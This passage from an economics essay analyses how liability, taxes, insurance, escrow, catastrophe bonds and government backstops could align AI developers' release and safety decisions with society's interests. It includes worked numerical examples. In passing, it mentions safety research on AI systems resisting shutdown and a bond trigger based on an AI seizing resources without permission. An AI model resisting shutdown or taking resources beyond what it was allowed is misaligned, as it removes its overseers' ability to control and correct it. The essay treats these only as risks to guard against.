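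Timing also matters, because profits tend to shrink as rivals copy a product, while its users keep benefiting. Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially captured about 7 percent of the gains and judged that their profits then eroded by about 20 percent a year. If copying starts only after release, a delay postpones all the later benefits too, and a regulator who looked only at the first year would set the liability about three times too high. But if a rival would have released much the same product a year later, the release brings those benefits forward by only a year, and counting all of them would make C too large.

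### What a wrong estimate of C does

Suppose a regulator sets the liability at 10 because it believes that C is 3. C is really 1, so the aligned liability is 40/2 = 20. With everything else as in the running example, the best choices are as follows.

| | Release now | Test first | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, if C is 1 | below 6% | 6% to 20% | above 20% |
| Firm with L = 10 | below 11% | 11% to 33% | above 33% |

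At risks between 6 and 11 percent, the firm releases at once when it should test first. At a risk of 9 percent, society's expected gain is 0.04 from immediate release and 1.10 from testing, so releasing at once lowers society's expected gain by slightly more than one period's profit. At risks between 20 and 33 percent, the firm tests a technology that it should abandon.

An error of 2 in C matters less when C is large, because the formula divides the harm by 1 + C. If C is estimated at 49 but is actually 47, the liability is only 4 percent too low. The liability is proportional to D, so halving the estimated harm halves the liability. For AI, estimates of harm vary much more than estimates of benefit, which is a good reason to set liability as a share of the harm where the law allows it.

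### Whether one figure can serve every use

A general-purpose AI model can write software, answer medical questions and produce propaganda, and a failure would do more harm in some of these uses than in others. Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model accounts for this by giving each sector its own level of damage from a disaster.

Society should let a sector adopt the technology once the damage it could cause there is below a threshold. This threshold rises over time, because the technology improves and a disaster seems less likely with each year that passes without one. The sectors where the technology could cause the least damage should therefore adopt it first.

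Because firms count only the damage they bear, they may adopt the technology in the wrong order as well as too early. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Suppose the yearly damage, as a multiple of what each sector produces, is as follows.

| | Whole damage | Damage firms bear | Damage firms escape |
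|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Social media | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Social media platforms adopt the technology before hospitals because the platforms bear less of the damage, although hospitals should adopt it first. A single tax on using the technology would delay both sectors without changing their order. Such a tax can produce the right result only if the sectors where society loses most are also those where firms lose most.

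A separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that its firms would not pay for, can correct both when sectors adopt the technology and in what order. The tax is higher where a disaster is more likely or the sector is less able to switch back to the old technology. With Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrative numbers, it would start at about 18 percent of output for hospitals and 143 percent for social media, which amounts to a ban because it exceeds the sector's output. The tax eventually falls towards zero if people learn about the danger faster than the technology improves.

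Setting these taxes requires a damage estimate for every sector, and nobody has a good estimate even for the economy as a whole. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider temporarily banning the most harmful uses while other sectors choose freely. They prove that if sectors differ only in their damage, and firms in every sector bear only part of the damage they cause, some ban of this kind is better than no regulation. Unlike a single tax, a ban can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, and combining the two generally works better than using either alone.

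A court can apply the same percentage to a small loss and a large one, so liability can adapt to different uses without a separate estimate of harm for each. But one percentage is right for every use only if the firm keeps the same share of the benefit in each. Suppose a developer earns 1 from software and 1 from biology research. The software use gives others a benefit of 5 and could cause harm of 4, while the biology use gives others a benefit of 1 and could cause harm of 36. The developer keeps 2 of the total benefit of 8, or a quarter, so paying a quarter of the harm leads it to release the whole model at the right time.

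If the firm can offer the two uses separately, however, it should pay half the harm from the biology use, or 18. If it paid only a quarter, or 9, then with the same 80 percent test it would release the biology use immediately at risks up to 12 percent, even though society would want it to start testing at about 6.5 percent.

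## What paying less than the full harm does to safety spending and victims

Under the alignment condition, a firm whose technology mostly benefits other people pays for only a small part of the harm it does. Besides the release date, liability affects how much a firm spends on safety and how much its victims receive, and a low liability can result in too little of both.

### Why doctors might pay less

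Legal scholars have had much the same argument about doctors. In a 2006 article, the law professors Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat proposed that courts adjust damages for an activity's other effects on the public. They argued that drivers should pay more than the harm they cause, because they impose risks on strangers, unless the state taxes that risk. They also argued that some kinds of doctors should pay less than the harm they cause, because these doctors give patients more than the patients pay for, and lower damages would encourage more of that work.

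Hylton (2006), in *Liability Externalities and the Law*, a comment on the article, quotes the formula behind this:

m − qd = b − ph.

The left side is what the doctor gets from one more procedure, which is the fee, m, minus the expected damages (the damages, d, times the probability q of having to pay them). The right side is what the procedure does for everyone else, which is its benefit, b, minus the expected harm (the harm, h, times its probability p). Suppose a procedure has a fee of $90, a benefit of $100 and a 10 percent chance of causing a harm of $300, for which the doctor always has to pay. The right side is then $70, and damages of $200 make the left side $70 too. With damages of $300, the doctor would get only $60 and would turn down a procedure that took $65 worth of time.

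Kim (2006), in *Strict liability versus negligence when the injurer's activity involves positive externalities*, concludes that if an activity affects others in ways besides accidents, a strict liability rule that minimizes only the cost of accidents doesn't lead to the best outcome for society. Negligence can do better if those other effects are good and courts consider them when setting the standard of care, but it can't if the effects are bad.

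The earlier driving example shows why this is plausible. Under the negligence rule, careful drivers made too many trips because they ignored $2 of expected harm per trip. If each trip also brought others $2 of benefit that drivers ignored, the two errors would cancel out and drivers would make the right number of trips.

Courts can award less than the full harm without making doctors careless. Cooter and Porat (2019), in *Torts and Restitution*, describe a doctor who skips a test that costs $20. Without the test, one patient in ten suffers a harm of $1,000. A court would normally award $1,000, but anything slightly above $200 is enough to make the doctor run the test, because a one-in-ten chance of paying $200 has an expected cost of $20. The lower award also gives the doctor less reason to avoid medicine. But to set it, the court has to know the cost of the test and how likely the harm was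 without it. It may know both for a hospital test, but it will rarely know either for an AI catastrophe.

### Whether customers' gains should count

Hylton accepts the general framework but doubts that it justifies lower damages for doctors. Most patients know they get more from treatment than they pay for, and he knows of no evidence that their demand fails to reflect this. Food also keeps people alive and able to work, yet the American market for food goes far beyond basic needs without any such help. He also thinks the law already takes external benefits into account, because it mostly applies negligence where the benefits roughly balance the external harms and strict liability where the harms are much larger.

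The objection is strong when applied to how many procedures doctors should carry out. A patient who is only just willing to have a treatment values it at about what it costs, so one more procedure creates little consumer surplus, however much other patients gain. The objection is weaker for release dates. A firm that postpones a product by a year withholds it from every customer, including those who would have gained most, so the whole surplus matters, not just the share of customers who are barely willing to buy. The case for reduced liability may therefore be stronger for AI developers than for doctors, whose situation inspired it.

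Hylton would rather have courts look more carefully at what the defendant caused. In an example from the 2006 article, an obstetrician wrongly chooses a cesarean, which has a 10 percent chance of causing $300 of harm. A vaginal birth would have had a 10 percent chance of causing a different harm of $200. If the cesarean causes harm, a court that finds negligence awards $300, although the wrong choice added only $100. Correcting this would lower the award without changing the rules on damages, and neutral medical experts could help courts make fewer mistakes.

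The same correction makes sense for AI. If hackers would have done $30 billion of damage without a model and did $40 billion with it, the model added $10 billion. The correction only reduces the defendant's liability to that $10 billion. It cannot justify charging the defendant for only a quarter of the added harm, so it cannot replace the alignment condition.

Hylton also worries that new rules on damages could weaken the incentive to take care. For AI developers, this is the more serious objection.

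### Safety work costs the firm more than it gets back

Under the aligned liability, the firm bears the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit, but it pays for safety work in full. In the running example (C = 3, D = 40 and an 80 percent test), suppose the prior risk is 20 percent, the liability is 10, and the firm could cut the risk to 15 percent before testing. The value to society of testing first would rise from 1.6 to 2.2, a gain of 0.6, of which 0.4 is avoided harm and 0.2 is a better chance of having a safe technology to use. The firm's own value would rise from 0.40 to 0.55, a gain of only 0.15. If the work costs 0.4, the firm won't do it, even though the gain to society exceeds the cost.

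In general, a firm with the aligned liability takes a safety measure only if the measure's value to society is at least 1 + C times its cost. That multiple is 4 here, but 50 for a firm that keeps only 2 percent of the benefit, like Nordhaus's average innovator.

Charging the firm for all the harm doesn't solve the problem, as the table shows.

| | Test first, no safety work | Safety work, then test | Never release |
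|---|---|---|---|
| Society | +1.60 | +1.80 | 0 |
| Firm with L = 10 | +0.40 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Firm with L = 40 | −0.80 | −0.75 | 0 |

The firm that owes 40 would do the safety work if it had to release the technology, but it can abandon the product instead, and it does, so society gets nothing. No smaller amount would lead the firm to both do the safety work and release the product. The safety work is worth its cost to the firm only if it owes at least 35, but if it owes more than 15, it can't do the work and still expect a profit.

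Full liability can even reduce what a firm will pay for a major improvement. Suppose a research project would cut the risk from 20 to 5 percent, which is worth 4 to society. A firm that owes 10 would spend up to 1 on it. A firm that owes 40 would spend no more than 0.55, because it could expect to earn only 0.55 from the product even at the lower risk.

*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) finds a similar conflict in a much more detailed model, in which a single firm develops a self-driving car and chooses its safety spending, launch date and price. Making the firm pay a larger share of accident costs produces a safer car in the long run. But the firm launches later and sells fewer cars, so it has less reason to invest in safety in the early years, and the first cars it sells are less safe than they would be if its share were smaller. If the share is too large, the firm may never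 develop the car.

Using numbers from the American car market, they find that the early losses outweigh the later gains, and that society would do best not to add to manufacturers' liability costs. A suitable negligence rule or a minimum safety standard may work better, since the firm then invests earlier. They also cite a 1988 survey of American firms in which about a third of respondents said the threat of liability had led them to make their products safer, and as many said it had stopped them from introducing new products.

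In their model, customers bear whatever part of the accident costs the firm doesn't, so they pay less for a dangerous car. This gives the firm a reason to invest in safety even when its liability is low. AI developers would have a similar incentive if their customers were the likely victims of a catastrophe and understood the risk, but they wouldn't have it for harm to strangers. (Customers who pay less for a riskier product are already charging the firm for part of the harm, so its liability should be lower than the formula suggests.)

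AI also often passes through several firms before it reaches a user. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers what happens when a model's provider is liable for accidents involving products that other firms build on it. Liability directly encourages spending on safety, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less reason to invest. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of safety costs involved. The provider may also pass its liability on by charging the other firms more for access.

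*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyzes an initial period in which attackers lack access while others prepare. In the main case, full liability is best if this period is long enough. But when delaying wider access would sacrifice valuable benefits, a shorter period with partial liability may be better. The value of early access can therefore justify both earlier release and weaker liability, as it does in the analysis by Choi and colleagues.

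### Paying the firm for the benefit it creates

Full liability would work if the firm also received the whole benefit. The state could do this by charging the firm 40 for a catastrophe and paying it 3, the external benefit, for each period of safe use. The firm's expected payoffs would then be those in the first row of the table. It would do the safety work, test the technology and release it if the test found nothing. This would work for any plan and any safety measure, because the firm's value, (1 + C)G − DH minus its safety costs, would equal society's value.

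The state would have to make each payment at the end of a period without a catastrophe. Otherwise a firm with an unsafe technology would receive the payment too.

The 2006 formula for doctors is meant to do something similar without a payment, by subtracting the external benefit from the damages. It fails when the expected external benefit is larger than the expected harm. In the running example without the safety work, others can expect to gain 2.4 from testing first and then releasing, while the expected harm is 1.6. Even damages of zero would leave the firm with too little, and the formula gives −20, which means paying the firm 20 if it causes a catastrophe. No sensible legislature would agree to that payment, which would leave the firm with no incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

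#### What the payment would cost

The payment is expensive: the technology has an 85 percent chance of being safe once the safety work is done, so the state can expect to pay 2.55. Compared with a liability of 10 and no payment, the firm is better off by 1.4, victims by 1.2 and customers by 0.15. These gains total 2.75, so society gains only 0.2 after subtracting the payment, before counting any harm from the taxes that fund it. For generative AI, a government that paid developers the whole estimated American consumer surplus would pay them more than OpenAI and Anthropic currently collect from all their customers.

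The state could recover some of the money by charging the firm a fixed fee whether or not it releases the technology. Such a fee doesn't affect the release decision, but a firm that expects it might never start developing the technology. A fee charged only on release would discourage some releases that society wants.

#### Whether the beneficiaries should pay

A legislature could instead ask the people who benefit to pay. Cooter and Porat examine why the law almost never requires this, although it often makes people pay for harm. In their example, a builder could plant a garden for $15. It would add $10 to the value of her house and $2 to each of five neighbors' houses, or $20 in all, but she won't plant it if she has to bear the whole cost.

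Their main explanation is that harm and benefit create different problems when many people are involved. They reject the idea that courts simply find benefits harder to measure than harms. If a factory needed the consent of everyone it might harm, any one of them could refuse and demand a large sum, which could stop many useful activities. The law therefore lets the factory go ahead and pay for the damage. With a garden, each neighbor hopes the others will contribute, and this free riding makes gardens rarer but doesn't prevent them all. If three of the five neighbors each gave $2, the builder would have a reason to plant the garden.

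Cooter and Porat still think the law should require payment somewhat more often. They set five conditions:

1. The people involved can't easily reach an agreement themselves.
2. There is little risk of overvaluing the benefit.
3. Enforcement doesn't cost more than it achieves.
4. Neither the state nor the market would provide the benefit anyway.
5. The activity doesn't have other effects that cancel out the gain.

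AI developers would have trouble with most of these. They already have contracts with their customers and can charge them more. Estimates of the benefit are uncertain, a rival might soon release much the same product, and some uses harm third parties. The argument for making beneficiaries pay is much stronger for people who gain from a technology without buying it, such as patients cured by a drug that someone else's AI discovered.

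Charging beneficiaries for everything they gain also removes their incentive to gain more. A neighbor who must pay the full value of what they get from a garden won't put in a window that faces it. For AI, this would discourage customers from learning to use the technology well. General taxes avoid this problem because the amount a customer pays doesn't depend on how much they gain.

#### Sharing the cost of safety work

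A cheaper solution is to share costs instead of paying for benefits. In the garden example, the neighbors get half the benefit, so they could pay half the cost, or $7.50. The builder then pays $7.50 for a garden worth $10 to her, so she plants it.

The same idea works for safety spending. If the firm keeps a quarter of the benefit and pays a quarter of the harm, it should also pay a quarter of the cost of safety work. The firm would then pay 0.1 for the measure that costs 0.4 and gain 0.15 from it, so it would take the measure. The state would pay 0.3 instead of an expected 2.55.

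The subsidy requires someone to check what the firm spends on safety, and a developer could describe ordinary engineering as safety work. It also doesn't reward precautions that never appear on a bill. Cooter and Porat point out that a builder who recovers only her costs has too little reason to search for good places for gardens. Similarly, a subsidy for safety tests wouldn't reward a manager for listening to a worried engineer. Still, the subsidy seems the more practical of the two schemes, at least for work that outsiders can inspect, such as testing by independent laboratories. But it leaves victims without compensation for most of the harm, whereas full liability would compensate them if the firm could pay.

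### When the worst harm is too large to charge for

The schemes above assume that the firm pays whatever share of a catastrophe's harm the law sets. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, consider products such as self-driving cars, which cause ordinary accidents but also carry an extreme risk for which full liability is impractical. They find that making the firm pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can increase social welfare. The higher payments discourage the firm from giving the AI too much control, which can be worthwhile even if the firm then does less research.

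Suppose a carmaker's software causes ordinary accidents that cost $100 million a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that costs $200 billion. The expected harm is $300 million a year. If the company could pay only $50 billion after such a failure, its expected liability would be $150 million a year. Charging it two and a half times the harm in ordinary accidents would raise its expected liability to $300 million, equal to the expected harm.

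But a correct total doesn't make the firm spend its research money on the right risk. The table shows how much each research project would save per year, in millions of dollars.

| The research halves | Society saves | Firm saves |
|---|---|---|
| Both risks | 150 | 150 |
| Only the risk of extreme failure | 100 | 25 |
| Only the risk of ordinary accidents | 50 | 125 |

Chen and Hua conclude that liability can lead the firm to do the efficient amount of "balanced" research, which reduces both risks together. But the firm has too little incentive to work on the extreme risk alone, and liability can't fully correct this. The published version of their paper adds that regulation limiting the extreme risk can perform better.

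This is a significant limit for AI developers, because some of the most important safety research is of the second kind. For example, work on keeping an AI system from resisting shutdown may not reduce its everyday mistakes. Higher damages for those mistakes would then do little to encourage this work, and could draw researchers away from it.

Charging more than the harm in ordinary accidents can be consistent with the alignment condition, because both depend on the total the firm expects to pay. If the carmaker kept only a quarter of the benefit, its expected liability should be $75 million a year, so $150 million would already be too much.

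### Compensating victims

With a liability of 10 for a harm of 40, victims are left with a loss of 30. In the running example without the safety work, a catastrophe follows a clean test in 4 percent of all cases, so victims' expected uncompensated loss is 1.2. Making the firm cover this loss in advance, for instance by paying 1.2 into a fund, would have the same effect as full liability. The firm's expected payoff would fall from 0.4 to −0.8, and it would abandon the product.

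The law can avoid this by separating what the firm pays from what victims receive. *Decoupling Liability* (Polinsky and Che, 1991) developed this idea to reduce the cost of lawsuits. If a defendant pays a great deal but the victim receives less, the defendant still has a reason to be careful, while fewer people find it worthwhile to sue. In the paper's model, the best system makes the defendant's payment as high as possible. That would be a mistake for a technology that brings large benefits to others, because the firm might never release it. But victims can also receive more than the firm pays. The firm could pay 10 and the victims could receive 40, with a public fund paying the remaining 30, much as the United States pays many people injured by vaccines from a fund.

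Customers could finance it, since they can expect a benefit of 2.4 from the technology and would keep half of that after contributing the 1.2. But a tax on each use would raise the price, and the firm would probably bear part of the tax through lower sales. General taxes would affect the release decision less, but people who get nothing from the technology would also have to pay them.

A separate payment makes cases harder to settle out of court. A victim who can get 40 by winning has no reason to accept 10 from the firm, unless the fund also adds to settlements. Polinsky and Che suggest that separating what the firm pays from what the victim receives may be desirable in settlements as well, if someone can monitor them. The sums at stake also affect how much each side spends on a case. Choi and Sanchirico (2004) trace this issue through the later debate in *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants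 Lose?*

People who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. Cooter and Porat make this point about patients, and it also applies to a hospital that could keep paper records in case its AI system fails. It hardly applies to people who have never used the technology and can do nothing about it. A fund could therefore reasonably pay bystanders in full but cover only part of large business customers' losses.

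#### The fairness objection

Many people will think it unfair for a firm to pay for only a quarter of the harm from a catastrophe it caused. On this view, liability exists to right a wrong between two parties, so benefits to third parties are irrelevant. If a heater burns down a neighbor's house, the manufacturer owes the neighbor the full value of the house, even if its other heaters keep thousands of people warm.

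The best reply is that the neighbor's claim to a house doesn't determine who should pay for it. If the manufacturer keeps a quarter of the benefit from its heaters and other people get the rest, there is a good case for dividing the loss the same way. A fund paid for by those who benefit would do this and still cover the neighbor's whole house.

This reply is much less convincing if the firm concealed what it knew about the danger, since most people would then want it to pay more, whoever benefited. It also depends on there being a fund, because without one, a lower liability leaves victims to bear more of the losses from a technology that benefited other people. Even a well-financed fund can't compensate the dead, and a national one might exclude victims abroad, including those in countries where hardly anyone had used the technology.

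## Collecting when the harm exceeds what the firm owns

A court can order a firm to pay $500 billion, but victims can collect only what the firm owns. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay what a court could award. Even a very large company is judgment-proof if it can cause a large enough loss. Shavell, who analyzed the problem in a 1986 article, explains in his later survey that judgment-proof firms tend to take too little care and engage in too many risky activities, because they don't pay for harm beyond their assets.

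### How much the firm must own

Let A be the firm's assets, in units of one period's profit. After a catastrophe the firm pays L if it has that much, and otherwise A. Its effective liability is therefore the smaller of the two, and its decisions match society's only if this smaller amount is D/(1 + C). A legislature can choose L but not A, so it has to check that

A ≥ D/(1 + C).

If the firm's assets pass this test, the aligned liability works as before. If they don't, raising the award makes no difference, because the firm treats any liability above A as equal to A.

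In the running example (C = 3, D = 40 and an 80 percent test), the firm needs assets of 10. If it has only 5, it releases immediately at risks up to 1/(1 + 0.8 × 5), or 20 percent, and abandons release only at risks above 1/(1 + 0.2 × 5), or 50 percent.

| Prior risk | Best for society | Firm with assets of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 11% | Release now | Release now |
| 11% to 20% | Test first | Release now |
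| 20% to 33% | Test first | Test first |
| 33% to 50% | Never release | Test first |
| Above 50% | Never release | Never release |

When the risk is 15 percent, the firm releases immediately and society's expected gain is 0.8. Testing first would raise that gain to 2.2. When the risk is 40 percent, the firm tests first, but 12 percent of the technologies that pass the test are unsafe, and society's expected loss is 0.8.

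The test is easier to pass than under full liability, which would require assets of 40. A practical advantage of the alignment condition is that it sets a smaller liability, which is easier to collect.

#### A developer worth $1 trillion

Suppose investors value an AI developer at $1 trillion, and half of that value is the profit they expect from a model it is about to release. The calculation already assumes that the firm earns nothing from an unsafe product, so liability can take only the other $500 billion. If the firm keeps a quarter of the benefit, the aligned liability is a quarter of the harm, and the firm can pay it in full for any catastrophe that costs up to $2 trillion. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the aligned liability would be $2.5 trillion, but the firm would act as if it owed only a fifth of that. A start-up with the same share of the benefit and $2 billion to lose could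 not pay the aligned liability for any harm above $8 billion.

A firm's market value is a better guide to what its owners could lose than to what victims could collect. If a catastrophe drove away customers and the firm's value fell from $500 billion to $100 billion, victims could collect at most $100 billion. The owners could still lose the whole $500 billion, which is the loss that matters when they decide whether to release the technology.

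Owners can also put a risky product in a separate company with few assets. Shavell discusses vicarious liability, which makes another party, such as a parent company or a lender, pay for harm the firm causes. That party has a reason to supervise the firm or refuse to finance it. But a lender that expects to pay will charge the firm for the risk, which leaves the firm with less to lose.

#### Minimum assets and negligence

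A legislature could forbid firms with assets below 10 from releasing the technology. Shavell calls such requirements a somewhat blunt instrument, because they also stop poor firms whose activities do more good than harm. In the running example, immediate release is best for society when the technology has a 5 percent risk, and a firm with assets of 5 would release it immediately. If the rule stopped that firm, society would lose an expected 5.6.

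A firm needs somewhat smaller assets to have reason to take due care under negligence than under strict liability, because taking care removes its liability entirely. If courts treat testing as due care, a firm with assets of 8 will start testing once the risk reaches 11 percent, as society would. Under strict liability, it would need assets of 10 to do the same. But under negligence the firm will still, as before, release any technology that passes the test, even if the prior risk was 60 percent. Negligence therefore reduces the judgment-proof problem for the decision to test, but not for the decision to abandon the technology.

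### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a firm that owns only 5 account for a liability of 10. The firm pays a premium before release, and the insurer pays the 10 if there is a catastrophe. If the premium equals the expected payment, the firm bears the expected cost of the whole liability in an amount it can afford. The table shows the effect at a risk of 15 percent.

| | Release now | Test first |
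|---|---|---|
| Society | +0.80 | +2.20 |
| Firm with assets of 5, uninsured | +0.95 | +0.70 |
| The same firm, insured for 10 | +0.20 | +0.55 |

The uninsured firm releases immediately. With insurance, it would pay a premium of 1.5 to release immediately but expect to pay only 0.3 if it tests first, so it tests.

The firm won't buy this insurance unless the law requires it. If it releases immediately without insurance, it can expect to pay 0.75, which is half the premium. Shavell gives the example of someone with $10,000 who buys cover for a liability of $100,000, and so pays to insure $90,000 of losses they would never have had to bear. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for compulsory insurance for the same reason, and cites studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect and some evidence that compulsory cover improves outcomes.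 Its author works for an AI insurer.

The premium must depend on what the firm does. If the insurer charged 1.5 whether or not the firm had tested, the firm would still gain 0.20 by releasing immediately but lose 0.65 by testing first, so it would release immediately. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can weaken the incentive to take care when insurers can't observe precautions, and that forbidding liability insurance may then work better.

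Release dates are easier to observe than most precautions. A car insurer can't see how attentively a customer drives, but a developer's insurer knows when the developer released a model and can ask for the test results. It is harder to judge whether the test would have found the danger. An insurer that can't judge this may give the same discount for a test that catches 80 percent of unsafe technologies as for one that catches 20 percent, and the developer will then choose the cheaper test.

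Past experience gives some support to both sides. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory cover by pointing to American car insurers, which fund an institute that rates vehicles on safety and need its ratings to be accurate. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied insurance against cyberattacks and found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and rarely enforced strict security requirements. Insuring against AI catastrophes is probably more like insuring against cyberattacks than insuring cars, because car insurers see thousands of crashes a day and can quickly learn which cars are dangerous.

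### Insurers' retreat from AI

Compulsory insurance also requires insurers willing to sell it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes how American insurers pulled back from covering AI in 2025 and 2026. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. More than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of an accusation alone. In July, the company that writes the standard wording confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

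Some of these insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. Specialist insurers have begun to sell AI cover, but with limits of only $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Insurers are cautious about covering AI mainly because they have little data on how often it fails or how much a typical failure costs, and because one faulty model could harm thousands of their customers at once. An insurer can cover 10,000 houses against fire because it knows few of them will burn down in the same year. But if 10,000 customers all use the same AI model and it fails, the insurer may have to pay all their claims at once.

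Developers have very little insurance compared with the harms discussed here. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. If it receives a quarter of the benefit from its technology, that insurance alone would align its release decision only for harms of up to $1.2 billion. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's insurance didn't cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

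This leaves a legislature with a difficult choice about how much insurance to require. In the first example, where the harm was $500 billion and the aligned liability was $100 billion, requiring $100 billion of insurance would effectively ban the release, because nobody sells that much. Society would then lose the $3.9 billion it could expect to gain from a release after testing. Requiring only the $300 million that the market offers would barely affect the firm's decision.

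Some large companies insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company they own. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this. A captive may have tax advantages, but its money comes from the firm it insures, so unless it buys cover from someone else, it adds nothing to what the firm could pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore would not let developers meet an insurance requirement with a pure captive.

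The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that concerns about the insurability of AI are exaggerated or unwarranted, and that a market will develop as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary claims, such as wrong advice from a chatbot. But the market for cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and it had a series of expensive but survivable breaches to learn from. (Allen, who wants government help for the AI market, received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the system of private safety verifiers he recommends.)

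### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

If ordinary insurers won't cover AI catastrophes, developers could insure each other through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes that the leading AI developers form one, which would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and fund shared safety research. The paper argues that ordinary liability isn't enough, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

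Oxford Law Blogs (2025) has a related proposal to make AI firms share the part of a liability that the responsible firm can't pay. This would make more money available to victims and give each firm a reason to watch the others. The firms might then set up their own mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

Sharing losses does not by itself improve release decisions, and it can make them worse. Suppose five developers each have assets of 5. Their combined 25 is more than enough to pay a liability of 10. If they split every loss equally, the firm responsible pays only 2. As an earlier table showed, a firm releases immediately at risks up to 38 percent if it would owe 2, but only up to 20 percent if it would lose all its assets. If the responsible firm pays its 5 first and the others pay the rest, its threshold stays at 20 percent. Under either arrangement, victims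 receive the full 10 but the firm still releases too early.

The mutual can correct this if it charges each member a premium based on the risk of its releases, or refuses to cover dangerous releases. It may judge those risks better than an ordinary insurer, because its members build similar models and know how they fail. Members also have a strong reason to examine each other's releases closely, since they could owe 5 for a product that earns them nothing.

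That reason may be too strong. At a risk of 5 percent, when society wants immediate release, the other four members expect to pay 0.25 between them and would prefer that the release never happened. A premium of 0.25 would compensate them for the risk, but not for the customers they would lose to the new product. Competitors with a say over each other's release dates could also use safety as an excuse to delay a rival, or agree to slow down together to raise prices. Independent assessors could reduce this problem, but the mutual would then benefit less from its members' knowledge.

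Five or ten members are also a small number for an insurer. A catastrophe caused by one developer could make customers and investors abandon them all, so the members' assets might shrink just when the mutual needed them. Having members pay in large sums beforehand would be more reliable, but setting that money aside is expensive.

### Money posted before release

A legislature could require the firm to place the whole liability in escrow, where an independent party would hold the money and give it back if nothing went wrong. Victims wouldn't have to pursue a bankrupt firm or insurer. A firm with assets of 5 that had to post 10 would need to raise the other 5 from investors. Those investors would lose their money in a catastrophe, so they would demand a higher return if the firm hadn't tested. Escrow would therefore affect the release date in a similar way to insurance priced on risk.

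Escrow is expensive when catastrophes are large and rare, because a large sum must stay in escrow even though it will almost certainly not be needed. In the first example, the firm would have to post $100 billion to release a product that earns $1 billion per period. Suppose a period is a year and money in escrow earns five percentage points less than investors require. The escrow then costs $5 billion a year, which is more than the product earns, so the firm does not release it.

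#### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond shares the cost of setting money aside among many investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bonds of this kind for AI, modeled on those that cover hurricanes and earthquakes:

1. Investors pay money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon.
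3. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the money goes towards the damages and the investors lose some or all of it.
4. Otherwise, the investors get their money back at the end.

The coupon would depend on an independent index of the developer's safety practices. If the index reflected testing, a developer that released a model without testing it would pay more, as it would under insurance priced on risk.

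The definition of a catastrophe determines how quickly and accurately the bond pays. Waiting for a court award is accurate but may take years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a set amount of resources without permission, is faster but may not match the harm people suffer. The proposal suggests combining the two, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court later confirms that the developer is liable. A third possibility is to pay when losses from AI across the industry pass a certain level. This avoids arguments over who was responsible but weakens each developer's incentive to be careful.

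The proposal estimates that five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, and that the market could later grow to $3 billion to $5 billion. Even $5 billion is a twentieth of the aligned liability in the first example. One reason investors like bonds that cover hurricanes is that hurricanes have little effect on share prices. Investors who own AI shares would want a higher coupon on bonds that cover an AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe would probably make those shares fall as well.

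The other difficulty is the price of the cover. The proposal assumes that investors expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and ask for a coupon of 10 to 14 percent, or five to seven times the expected loss. In the first example, the expected liability after a clean test is $0.2 billion. At six times that amount, the cover would cost $1.2 billion, more than the $0.98 billion the firm expects to earn, so the firm would shelve a technology that society wants.

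The legislature could respond by requiring less cover. For a firm with nothing else to lose, about $17 billion of cover priced at six times the expected loss affects the release decision as much as $100 billion of cover priced at the expected loss. But victims would receive only $17 billion. Cover that leads the firm to release at the right time can therefore be much too small to compensate victims, and a public fund would have to make up the difference.

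### A government backstop

Governments can bear larger losses than insurers or bond investors. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses that aren't catastrophic, and government reinsurance for the largest losses. Allen recommends a similar structure, modeled on the American system for nuclear accidents. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout also draws on nuclear power to argue for compulsory insurance, with strict but limited liability for developers. According to Allen, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches a first layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

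A government backstop ensures that victims are paid, but the firm may then ignore the losses that the government covers. Suppose a developer pays the first $0.5 billion of a $100 billion liability, five developers including it split the next $20 billion equally, and the government pays the rest. The responsible developer pays $4.5 billion. In the first example, it would expect to gain $1.87 billion from immediate release and $0.97 billion from testing first. It would therefore release immediately, leaving society $4.1 billion worse off than if it had tested first.

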